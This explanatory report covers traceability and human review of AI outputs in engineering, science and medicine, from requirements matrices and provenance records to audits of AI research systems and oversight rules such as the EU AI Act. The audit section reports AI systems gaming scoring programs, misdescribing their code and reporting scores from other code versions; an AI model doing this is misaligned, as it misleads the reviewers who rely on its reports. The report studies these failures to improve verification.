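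- Criterion 3 covers tools that could only miss an error and whose results the team uses for nothing else. AdaCore, a software company, gives the example of a checker that confirms that code follows the project's coding rules.

An AI system that wrote flight code would fall under criterion 1 unless people verified the code independently. The same system could fall under criterion 3 if it only checked code for violations of the coding rules.

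### Using AI to find missing links

Making links by hand is slow. *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations* (2025) describes a team that updates its matrices automatically whenever someone changes a project file, while people still write the requirements, code and tests. This works when the team records its links from the start. If it hasn't, AI can search the finished documents for links, with mixed results.

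In *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings*, Huang, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could find the links between high-level and low-level requirements in Japanese documents from an industrial system. Practitioners had identified 171 links in the test documents, and 110 of them involved an image, such as a diagram or a table stored as a picture. A text-only system found 17 links. The team's system, which also reads images, found 49, but 96 of the 145 links it proposed were wrong. When the team also kept lower-confidence proposals, the system found 67 correct links among 359 proposals. The company's requirements could not be sent to outside services, so the team used models that fit on a single graphics processor. Larger models might do better.

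In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) tested two larger models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models nine goals from the Rust programming language project, along with the matching task lists and developer discussions, and asked for the five most relevant discussion fragments for each goal or task list. With the best prompt, 91% of GPT-5.5's choices for the task lists were valid, as were 73% of each model's choices for the broader goals. The team could not measure how many links the models missed, because nobody had a complete list of the correct links in the 80,642 messages. Reviewers rated the models' explanations of valid links at about 4.2 out of 5. They did not rate explanations of wrong links, so the study does not show how persuasive those were.

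*ReqToCode* (2026) reports a much higher figure, stating that an earlier system was 98.87% accurate at validating links between automotive requirements. Validating a proposed link is a different task from finding one, and accuracy can be misleading when links are rare. For example, a program that answered "no link" for all 13,097 possible pairs of requirements in Huang and colleagues' test documents would be 98.7% accurate without finding any links.

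How requirements are written also affects how easily they can be traced. In *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, Hey and Frattini (2026) looked for 28 kinds of writing defect in 189 descriptions of software functions and ran five link-finding methods on them. Sentences that did not begin with a noun phrase, and so often left out who performs the action, made links harder to find. Implementation details, which reviewers usually count as a defect, made links easier to find, probably because such details use the same words as the code.

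An engineer who reviews an AI system's proposed links can reject the wrong ones but won't see the ones the system missed. A team that treats the resulting matrix as complete is therefore relying on something nobody has verified. A safeguard that takes less work is to record each link, and the reason for it, when the designer makes the decision. Song (2026), in *Engineering as Code*, explains that a digital building model may show a pipe passing through a wall without recording whether the designer intended it, so automated checkers raise many false alarms. Song proposes that designers declare such relationships in text, and reports a prototype that checks 64 rules for a rack of telecoms equipment in under 200 milliseconds.

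### What an assurance case adds

A matrix shows which calculation supports a requirement, but not why the calculation is good enough. An assurance case sets out that reasoning. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, describe its five parts, which the deflection requirement can illustrate:

| Part | Entry for the floor beam |
|---|---|
| Claim | The beam is stiff enough for this floor |
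| Evidence | A calculated deflection of 21.1 mm |
| Argument | The code allows 24 mm, and the formula is valid for a uniformly loaded beam on two supports |
| Context | The edition of the code and the use of the room |
| Assumption | The load is 10 kN per metre |

Writing down the assumption makes it easier for a reviewer to challenge. In the matrix, the load appears only in the requirement's wording, so a reader may take it for granted.

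Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the assurance case implied by DO-178C, which lists objectives without always explaining why meeting them makes software acceptable. They found these reasons hard to discern. They also observed that the guidance relies fundamentally on the system requirements and a separate safety process. A team could therefore meet every software objective and still build the wrong thing if a system requirement was faulty. The assurance case format also does not prevent bad arguments or make them convincing.

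### Where a learned component breaks the chain

With a neural network, engineers can no longer trace requirements to the code that implements them. Suppose a camera system must recognise runways. In conventional software, engineers would write low-level requirements for detecting edges and markings, then trace each piece of code to one of them. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers. Its behaviour comes from parameters that a training program adjusted to fit labelled images, and no single parameter implements a written requirement.

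The backward search for unwanted functions fails for the same reason. If nearly all the training images showed dry runways, the network may depend on the look of dry tarmac, and this dependence would not appear in any document. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) concludes that traditional standards such as DO-178C are not adaptable enough to certify such systems.

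Developers can trace the data and the training in place of the missing link. For example, they can link a requirement to recognise runways in rain to a description of the rain conditions the system must handle, and then to a requirement for enough accurately labelled images taken in those conditions. Further links lead to the dataset version, the training record, the finished model and its results on separate test images. These records form part of EASA's learning assurance, described earlier. They show that the developers trained and tested the network for rain, but the evidence that it works in rain is statistical, so a good average result does not explain or guarantee what the network will do with any particular new image.

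A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is turning this approach into a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the standard's W-shaped process, in which the first V covers design and validation and the second covers implementation and verification on the hardware that will fly. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

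Using AI to help design a beam does not create this problem, because the finished beam contains no neural network. An engineer can check the design by calculation, regardless of how the AI system arrived at it.

### A design loop with outside checks

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, published such a system in August. A user describes a structure in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into dimensions, materials and loads. Three kinds of check follow:

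1. Solver. The system uses a finite-element program, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates how it deforms. The team tested the program on ten standard cases. Its results had to be within 1% of textbook formulas or within 2–3% of a separate program for more complex structures.
2. Model. Before each calculation, the system confirms that the structure has connected parts, supports and loads. It then shows the user a drawing to approve. This step is meant to catch misreadings, such as confusing the span with the total length.
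3. Code. The system compares the results with limits on deflection, stress and slenderness. The deflection limit for a beam on two supports is span/250, as in the matrix above.

If a design fails, the system sends the model feedback on which limit the design broke, by how much and in which direction to change the design. The model then revises the design, up to ten times. Once a design complies, another loop tries to improve its safety, economy and efficiency.

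The team tested 44 cases. Without the loops, 56.8% of designs complied, whether the team used a single prompt, one AI agent with tools or five agents working together. With the loops, 98.6% of 440 runs complied. The six or so failures were all frames with a faulty basic layout, which the system could not change. It marked these designs as failed and listed the remaining violations for an engineer. On a subset of nine cases, removing the repair loop reduced compliance from 100% to 71.1%, which supports the team's view that the outside checks were responsible for the improvement.

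The system also searches two Chinese codes, one for concrete and one for steel, and attaches a clause number and excerpt to violations. Nobody measured whether these were the right clauses. Removing the clause search left compliance at 100% on the same subset, so the repairs did not depend on the citations. The system checks the design against limits already in its program and retrieves the clause afterwards, so it could apply one limit and cite a clause that contains a different one.

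### Limits of the 98.6%

The test set covers only beams, trusses and frames modelled in two dimensions and assumed to spring back fully when unloaded. The team generated the cases by varying features such as span, load and number of storeys, so they do not include the irregular layouts and conflicting demands of real projects. The paper is also inconsistent about which cases were undersized. It classes 23 as undersized at the start, including eight beams on two supports, but its results show that, without the loops, all beams of that type passed and only 19 cases failed. This casts doubt on its breakdown of how much each loop contributed, but not on the overall rise in compliance.

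The same checker guided the repairs and tested whether they had succeeded, so the 98.6% figure measures only whether the designs passed that program's rules. Registered engineers have not yet assessed the designs blind. A script answered the system's questions to the user, so the experiments did not test whether people notice a misread dimension in the drawing.

A larger study by a separate team shows how much the results depend on the choice of checker. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that can also change a building's layout. When the team replaced the physics program with a language model as the judge, the model accepted 49.4% of designs, but only 20.6% complied, so 58% of the designs it accepted were non-compliant. A stronger language model was no better as a judge. Neither model was given the results of a structural calculation.

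Jiang and colleagues' system also made errors because its design loop left out some rules. With one language model, 91.3% of its designs met the limits used during design, but only 35.6% also passed separate earthquake and wind simulations and met a rule that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth. Many designs had thick columns that left too little clear span between them. Adding the span rule to the loop raised the share that passed every check to 45.4%.

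### A correct calculation from a misread requirement

The steel beam in the matrix shows an error that all these checks can miss. The deflection at the middle of a uniformly loaded beam on two supports is

δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI)

where w is the load per metre, L is the span and E is the stiffness of the material, 200 GPa for steel. I is the second moment of area, which measures how well the shape of the section resists bending. Suppose an AI system proposes a section with I = 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ m⁴:

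δ = (5 × 10,000 × 6⁴) / (384 × 200 × 10⁹ × 3.0 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.0281 m = 28.1 mm

This exceeds the 24 mm limit by about 17%. When told to stiffen the beam, the system proposes a section with I = 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ m⁴, which reduces the deflection to 21.1 mm, within the limit.

Now suppose the beam supports a 4 m wide strip of classroom floor. The client's brief gives a load of 2.5 kN per square metre for offices and 3.0 for classrooms, but the system used the office figure. The correct load is 3.0 × 4 = 12 kN per metre, not 10.

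| Load per metre | I (m⁴) | Deflection | Limit of 24 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kN, as the system read it | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 28.1 mm | Fails |
| 10 kN, as the system read it | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 21.1 mm | Passes |
| 12 kN, as the brief requires | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 25.3 mm | Fails |

If the system takes a plausible but wrong load from another line of the brief, the solver's arithmetic is still right, the model still has a span, supports and a load, and the code check still applies the correct limit. The drawing could look normal too, because a beam carrying 10 kN per metre looks the same as one carrying 12. Luo and colleagues tested 33 awkward requests, including some with missing or conflicting dimensions. Three failed at first, and all passed after the team fixed the problems. But the wrong load in this case is neither missing nor in conflict with anything else the system has read.

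Removing material from a design can make this kind of error more serious. In Luo and colleagues' study, the loops cut material use by 5.8%, and the average of each design's lowest safety factor fell from about 10.4 to 6.7. That is still a wide margin on average, but the extra material in an oversized beam can keep it safe if the system misreads the load, so removing that material makes a correct reading more important.

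The engineer, who usually remains legally responsible for the design, therefore needs links from each input to the exact line of the requirement and from the requirement to the calculation. A colleague who has not seen the calculation can read the load from the brief and compare it with the number the system used. The system can also report the load at which the design would fail. For the stiffer beam, this is about 11.4 kN per metre, only 14% above the assumed load, so the colleague knows that even a small misreading of the load would matter.

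## Tracing AI research findings to data, code and literature

Scientists have to judge a new finding by the data, analysis and reasoning behind it, because they have no equivalent of the requirements and engineering codes that an engineer can check a design against. They can do this only if the researcher or the AI system kept a record.

### What a traceable finding needs

Suppose an AI system analyses a laboratory's measurements and concludes that a drug reduced tumour growth in mice by 30%. Another scientist who wants to trace that conclusion needs six things:

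| Record | For the mouse study |
|---|---|
| Data version | The exact file of tumour measurements, identified by a hash, and the rule for leaving out any mice |
| Code | The version of the script that calculated the 30% |
| Parameters | Settings such as the cutoff for outliers and the seed for any random step |
| Environment | The versions of the programming language and statistics library, whose default settings can change |
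| Run log | Every analysis the system ran, in order, with its output and errors |
| Cited passages | The sentences in earlier papers that the conclusion relies on, such as one linking tumour size to survival |

The data, code, parameters and environment let the scientist recalculate the 30%. The run log shows what else the system tried. This matters more with AI because an AI system can run many analyses in minutes. If the drug does nothing and the system tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the system reported only one significant analysis, its code would still run correctly, so the scientist would need the log to find the other 19.

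*Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) lists the minimum to record about an AI system: the model and its version, its settings, the prompts and interaction logs, the outputs, and the edits people made afterwards. Scientists need this record because they often can't repeat the AI's part of the work. The same model can take different steps on a second run, or its developer may have withdrawn it.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a November run in which the researchers used an AI assistant to check research results. They archived the whole run, including the input, a frozen list of claims, the raw output of each tool and a log of events. Freezing the list prevents anyone from quietly rewording a claim after it fails a check, and a file of hashes reveals later changes to the archive.

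### Standards for recording provenance

Software can read another laboratory's records only if both laboratories use a common format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published one called PROV in 2013. It describes entities, such as a dataset or a chart; activities, such as running a script; and agents, which are the people, organisations or programs responsible. It also defines standard relations between them, such as that an activity used one entity and generated another.

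*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She uses the provenance record to trace the chart back to the step that drew it, then to figures grouped by region, and finally to a government dataset and a list of regions. The record also names the person who did the work and his employer. She can then check whether the error is in the original data, the grouping or the drawing.

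RO-Crate is a format for packaging research files with a description that software can read. The description can cover who made the files, what equipment and software they used, who paid for the work and how others may reuse it, according to eScience Lab's *RO-Crate specification 1.2 released* (2025). *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2024) applies the format to individual runs of an automated analysis.

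PROV can record software as an agent, but it predates language models and has no standard place for a prompt. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds prompts, responses and model settings, and links them to the rest of the work. Its example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several control choices, and a language model picks one. A bad choice can affect every later layer, so an engineer needs to trace a flaw to the prompt and response where it began. The printer's live data link was still under development, so the team showed how such a record would work but not whether it helps engineers find faults.

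A complete record can still describe a badly supported finding. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, distinguishes what influenced a result from what supports it. For example, an AI agent might choose a drug dose because of a false note in its memory. The record would correctly link the note to the dose, but the note would not be evidence for the dose. PROV has no direct way to express that one thing supports or contradicts another, so someone has to judge that separately, as with the medical citations discussed earlier. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in the survey tests the whole chain.

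### How accurate were Kosmos's statements?

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective and works for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers in an average run. Every statement in its reports cites a paper or a notebook, which is a file that contains analysis code and its output.

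To measure accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three reports it considered representative. Expert scientists marked each statement as "supported", "refuted" or "unsure". They redid the data analyses, checked statements about earlier research against the literature, and judged whether interpretations followed from the results. When an expert answered "unsure", the team clarified the statement if it was badly worded and asked again.

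| Type of statement | Accurate | Count implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The evaluators could not see the code or papers that Kosmos cited. This made their check more independent, since they couldn't rely on Kosmos's reasoning. But it also means the 79.4% measures whether the statements were accurate, not whether their citations supported them, so a correct statement that cited the wrong notebook would have passed.

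For data analysis, a working link can lead a reader to the error. Kosmos reported a strong correlation between a type of fat and a molecule called carnosine in one group of mice. The evaluator found no significant correlation and concluded that Kosmos had somehow mixed up the values for some of the animals. A reader could look in the notebook for the line where that happened.

### Why interpretation is hardest to trace

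An interpretation usually combines several results with background knowledge, so it has no single source. A reader can confirm each of these and still not know whether together they justify the conclusion.

In a study of brain cooling in mice, Kosmos found that some of the building blocks of DNA and RNA had decreased in the cooled brains while the products made from them had increased. It also found papers describing how cells recycle these molecules to save energy, and concluded that the brains were recycling them rather than making new ones. The measurements closely matched the human researchers' own analysis, and the papers were relevant. However, distinguishing recycling from new production requires measurements over time, and the dataset recorded the molecules' levels at only one moment. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the conclusion is not definitive. A link to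 the dataset could not have revealed this problem to the reader, because the necessary measurements were missing from it.

Kosmos also tended to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance. In the same study, one type of fat made up 31.0% of a group of membrane fats in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos interpreted this as an adaptation to cold. The evaluator rejected the interpretation because the difference was small and the untreated mice, at 30.6%, fell in between.

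With only 19 interpretations in the sample, the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The 57.9% may also be too high, because the evaluators were told to assume that the results behind each interpretation were correct. If each interpretation rested on one result, and those results were accurate 85.5% of the time whether or not the reasoning was sound, only about half of the interpretations would be both well reasoned and based on a correct result.

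Checking these claims takes a lot of expert time. A typical report contains three or four discoveries, each with about 25 claims, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated method that reliably identifies which claims are accurate, new and important.

### Comparing a finding with chance

A scientist can rerun an analysis and get the same number without knowing whether it means anything. A null model can help by estimating how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) used null models to test three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced from public data on radiation and cancer. They rebuilt each analysis and compared the genes Kosmos had chosen with thousands of random choices from the same data.

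| Kosmos's claim | Result | Random choices that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA damage response genes predict how strongly radiation activates p53, a gene that protects against cancer | Correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% | False |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation switches on a group of genes | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Supported |
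| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation switches off another group | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% | Not supported |
| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer after treatment | Concordance of 0.613 in 248 patients | 1.66% | Uncertain |

The p53 claim failed because three-quarters of the random sets of five genes did as well as the genes Kosmos had picked. Counting gives nearly the same figure, since 18 of the 24 ways to rank four cell lines (75%) produce a rank correlation of at least 0.40, positive or negative. Even a perfect correlation would occur by chance in 2 of the 24 rankings (8%), so no result from four cell lines could have met the usual 5% standard. The data were too few to rule the claim out, although Nusrat and Nusrat call it false, and too few to confirm it, so Kosmos was wrong to present it as a discovery.

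The prostate result is uncertain because two measures conflicted. The first, concordance, is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher risk score relapses first, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The twelve genes outperformed more than 98% of random gene sets on this measure. But 37% of random sets showed at least as large a difference in risk between patients with high and low scores, so the twelve genes may be no better than a random set.

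Nusrat and Nusrat count one success, one failure and one ambiguous result. They treat CDO1 and OGT as a single hypothesis, so the count doesn't show that OGT failed. The success also needs confirmation. In a test with 10,000 random genes, 0.39% is 39 genes, and a system that searched the data for strong correlations would probably find one like these. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos, so the next step is to test CDO1 on new ones.

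### Google's chain of evidence

Google's ScientistOne, an experimental system that carries out computing research and writes papers about it, links its claims to evidence as it works. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) specifies the evidence that each type of claim needs. A citation must lead to a real paper that matches the description given of it, a number must be traceable to a recorded output, and a method must be traceable to the code that implements it. A conclusion must follow from other supported claims.

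The system retrieves papers from a scholarly database and reads up to 100 in full. It then develops solutions to the research problem, scores them and keeps the logs. Before drafting the paper, it writes an outline in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to a log line, score or reference. A program checks the tags, and a language model looks for contradictions and exaggeration.

Drafting can introduce new errors, so a claim verifier checks the text again. It compares numbers with the logs, citations with the abstracts of the cited papers, and methods with the experiment records. The system rewrites or removes claims that fail. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1%) matched their log line to within 5%, and most of the other 12 were flagged by mistake.

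The team also built a separate audit for finished papers, with four checks:

- Score verification reruns the code and compares the result with the score in the paper.
- Specification violation looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.
- Reference verification looks up every reference in scholarly databases.
- Method-code alignment compares the paper's description of its method with the code.

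Meng and colleagues applied the audit to 15 papers from each of five systems. They left one task out of score verification because its scores depend on the computer's speed.

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers with rule violations | Fabricated references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
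| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

Some failures would be hard to notice by reading the paper alone. AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 25.39 for code that scored 22.79. The higher score was real but came from a different version of the code, so linking a score to a log is not enough unless the log also identifies the version. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within 3% of the rerun's score but described an algorithm that its code did not contain.

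### How far to trust the audit

ScientistOne's lead is smaller than the table suggests. AI Scientist-v2 also had no fabricated references, because it too retrieves references before writing. The check covers only whether a reference exists, and Meng and colleagues leave checking whether it supports the claim to future work. They also advise against comparing AI Scientist-v2 with the others on rule violations and methods, because it was a poor fit for these tasks.

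ScientistOne's clean record on rule violations is too favourable. One of its programs moved values between the columns of a table to raise its score, and AI-Researcher was given a violation for doing the same thing. The audit uses the majority of five separate judgements from a language model, and only one of the five flagged ScientistOne's program. Meng and colleagues disclose this and a similar case from DeepScientist, but they count both programs as clean in their table.

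The one ScientistOne paper that failed the method check described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed set of routing rules that used no language model. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's public summary under the system's newer name, gives the same phrase as an example of the errors in competing systems.

The same team designed the system and the audit, so an outside group should repeat the comparison and include research that has no automatic scoring program, such as biology. Neither the claim verifier nor the audit adequately checks conclusions. Meng and colleagues report that exaggerations such as "near-optimal" still got through, the same weakness that lowered Kosmos's accuracy on interpretation.

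### Fabricated references in published papers

Fabricated references are also becoming more common in the published literature. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a letter to *The Lancet* from Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a paper that did not exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate. The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread. This timing suggests that the tools are the main cause, although the researchers could not observe how anyone wrote a paper.

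Topaz's team found 4,406 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. By February, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of these papers. Review articles had a 57% higher rate than other papers, which is worrying because clinicians and guideline panels often rely on reviews instead of reading every study. *Nature* reported that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references generated by AI.

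The audit used AI to separate fabrications from formatting mistakes. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane said the team had validated this on 500 records but had published too little detail about its methods. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, objected that the audit treats a reference central to a paper's conclusion the same as an incidental one. He considers inaccurate citations of real papers a bigger problem and much harder to detect.

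Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of medical journals, argue that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz would retract only if the fabricated references are central to the conclusions. In his data, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but one had 18 out of 30. Topaz's approach is fairer to the scientific result, but even one fabricated reference gives editors good reason to check the rest of the paper.

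arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, has introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it. The difficulty is enforcement, since moderators see the finished paper and not the work behind it. A reference that does not exist is strong evidence that nobody checked, but a misinterpreted real paper could be an ordinary human mistake. An author with one fabricated reference may therefore be easier to punish than one who misrepresents twenty real papers. A ban on every author would also affect people who had no part in preparing the references.

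### When a computer checks every step

Mathematics is the exception, because a program can check every step of an argument. Mathematicians or AI systems write the theorem and its proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.

In October 2026, the AI company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of one of the longest proofs in mathematics, the classification of the finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

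When an AI system writes such a proof, nobody has to show that the system is reliable, because the kernel verifies every step. People must still trust the kernel, but it is far smaller than a language model, and they can check the proof again with an independently written checker.

Experts still have to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Informally, the theorem states that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several known families or is one of 26 exceptions. The formal version needs a precise definition of each family and exception. If someone defined a family so broadly that it included every simple group, the theorem would be trivial, and the kernel would still accept it. Contradictory assumptions are just as dangerous because anything can be proved from them.

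Some errors come from the conventions of the formal language. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and dividing by zero also gives 0. So a statement can look right to a mathematician but mean something else.

A reviewer should read the final statement and every definition it depends on, then ask the proof assistant to list the axioms the proof uses. The list exposes any steps left unproved. The reviewer can also test the definitions by using them to prove known facts, such as that the smallest of the 26 exceptions has 7,920 elements. These checks take much less work than reading 15,000 pages, but they require someone who knows the subject. A checked proof doesn't show that the people who submit it understand it, and at least one conference now asks authors to demonstrate that they do.

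## Setting out who decides, what they can reject and what is recorded

Medicine and engineering have no equivalent of a proof assistant for most advice, so a person has to decide whether to accept, change or reject it. That person has review authority only if the organisation recognises their power to make this decision and gives them the time and information to make it.

### What a reviewer needs

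The reviewer must be competent in the subject. A surgeon who has never used a liver score can see that 2.37 is above 1.3, but may not think to ask whether the patient was ill on the day of the blood test. The reviewer also needs access to the basis for the advice and enough time to read it. The FDA's review criterion is meant to secure that access.

An organisation can weaken doctors' power to reject an AI tool's advice without forbidding them to reject it. If accepting advice takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, doctors have a reason to accept it when in doubt. Ranking doctors by how often they reject the advice has the same effect.

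Finally, the reviewer needs a fallback, because rejecting an output leaves the question unanswered. A clinician can calculate the liver score by hand and read the guideline. If an engineering firm no longer employs anyone who can size a beam without the tool, it can't reject a design without delaying the project. The firm can test whether it has a fallback by switching the tool off for a day and seeing whether the work still gets done.

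### How three professions assign responsibility

American courts generally judge malpractice by whether the clinician gave the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have given in the same circumstances. Following an AI system's advice does not by itself meet that standard. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, issued guidance in 2024 that holds doctors responsible for how they respond to an AI system's recommendations. Under the guidance, doctors should be prepared to explain why they followed a recommendation and should document their reasons if they depart from one. This makes disagreeing slightly more work than agreeing, which a hospital can correct by asking for a one-line reason in both cases.

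The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that the standard of care also discourages doctors from acting on unusual AI advice, even when it is right. A doctor who follows such advice departs from normal practice and could be held liable if the patient is harmed. The safest legal course is therefore to use AI only to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway. If following AI becomes normal practice, the incentive could reverse, and doctors would have more need to justify rejecting its advice.

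Before sealing a design, a licensed American engineer must have been in "responsible charge" of it, which the model law for state licensing boards defines as direct control and personal supervision of the work. Checking a finished design may therefore not be enough. An engineer who uses AI to size a floor beam should choose the load, the building code and the limits, and be able to change them during the design.

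The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers applied this principle to AI in a 2024 case. An engineer had used an AI drafting tool to produce design documents and reviewed them only superficially. The documents contained errors, including missing safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, but it did not object to the tool itself.

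Co-authors of a scientific paper share responsibility for it. Maruccia (2026) quotes an arXiv moderator's summary of the server's code of conduct, under which every author is fully responsible for the whole paper, however its contents were produced. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, also holds authors fully responsible in its *Call for Papers* and requires them all to be human. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors bars chatbots from authorship because a chatbot cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy.

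A rule that makes every author fully responsible for the whole paper is demanding when there are thirty authors, most of whom can't check the parts outside their own field. But authors rarely face the time pressure of a clinician with a patient waiting, and they can usually delay submission until someone has checked the references and rerun the code.

### STOC's test of understanding

An author who signs a paper accepts responsibility for it, but can do so without understanding the work. STOC 2027 therefore requires a video for each paper in which an author explains it. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. The committee worried that authors who did this would be unable to answer basic questions about their results at the conference.

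STOC's *Author Video Instructions* calls for a 20 to 30 minute video on the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the technical difficulties. At least one listed author must present and be visible. AI may help with the slides and editing but may not generate the presentation. The video cannot correct an error or supply a missing proof. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

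Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. Reviewers can therefore reject a paper with a correct theorem because its authors can't explain it. This rule goes further than the responsibility rules, which apply penalties only after someone has found a fault. It could also penalise good researchers who present badly on camera.

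The video is still a fairly weak test. One author can present on behalf of all the others, and a presenter could read out an explanation written by an AI system, since nobody is there to ask questions. Watching videos for all 1,665 submissions that STOC lists would also take about 555 to 833 hours, or roughly six to eight hours each if split among the committee's 99 members. A short live interview about a sample of papers would be harder to fake. STOC describes its new policies as experiments.

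A hospital could use the same idea by choosing a few accepted recommendations each month and asking the clinician to explain, without the AI's answer on screen, why the advice suited the patient.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

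- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

*Article 26* covers the deployer, such as a hospital. It has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together, the articles cover competence, access to information and the power to reject an output. They do not mention reviewers' time, although "support" could include it, and they do not expressly protect reviewers from being penalised for rejecting an output. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital might therefore claim to comply while giving its reviewers thirty seconds per case. The Commission must issue guidelines on both articles, which could rule this out.

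The Act comes closer to requiring a fallback. If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A hospital can suspend use safely only if it has another way to do the work.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A wrong treatment can do as much harm as a wrong identification, but the Act lets the provider and deployer decide how many people review a medical AI's output.

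Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, like the logging duties, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Systems on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private hospital that buys a diagnostic system in 2027 could therefore use it for years without these duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes.

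The rules could change again before then. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that lawmakers rejected a proposal to remove medical devices from most of the Act, but Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) notes that a pending revision of medical device law could make that law the primary framework. The Omnibus has already moved the AI requirements for machinery into the machinery rules. A program that sizes floor beams does not clearly fall into any of these groups, so the engineer's professional duties matter more than the Act.

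### How long a full check takes

Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a clinician needs two to five minutes to resolve an ambiguous reference, such as an author's name and a year, and check that the paper supports the claim. If each of the 28 claims in a typical answer has one such reference, the full check takes:

28 × 2 = 56 minutes, or 28 × 5 = 140 minutes

In a 15-minute consultation, a clinician who did nothing else could check between three and seven claims.

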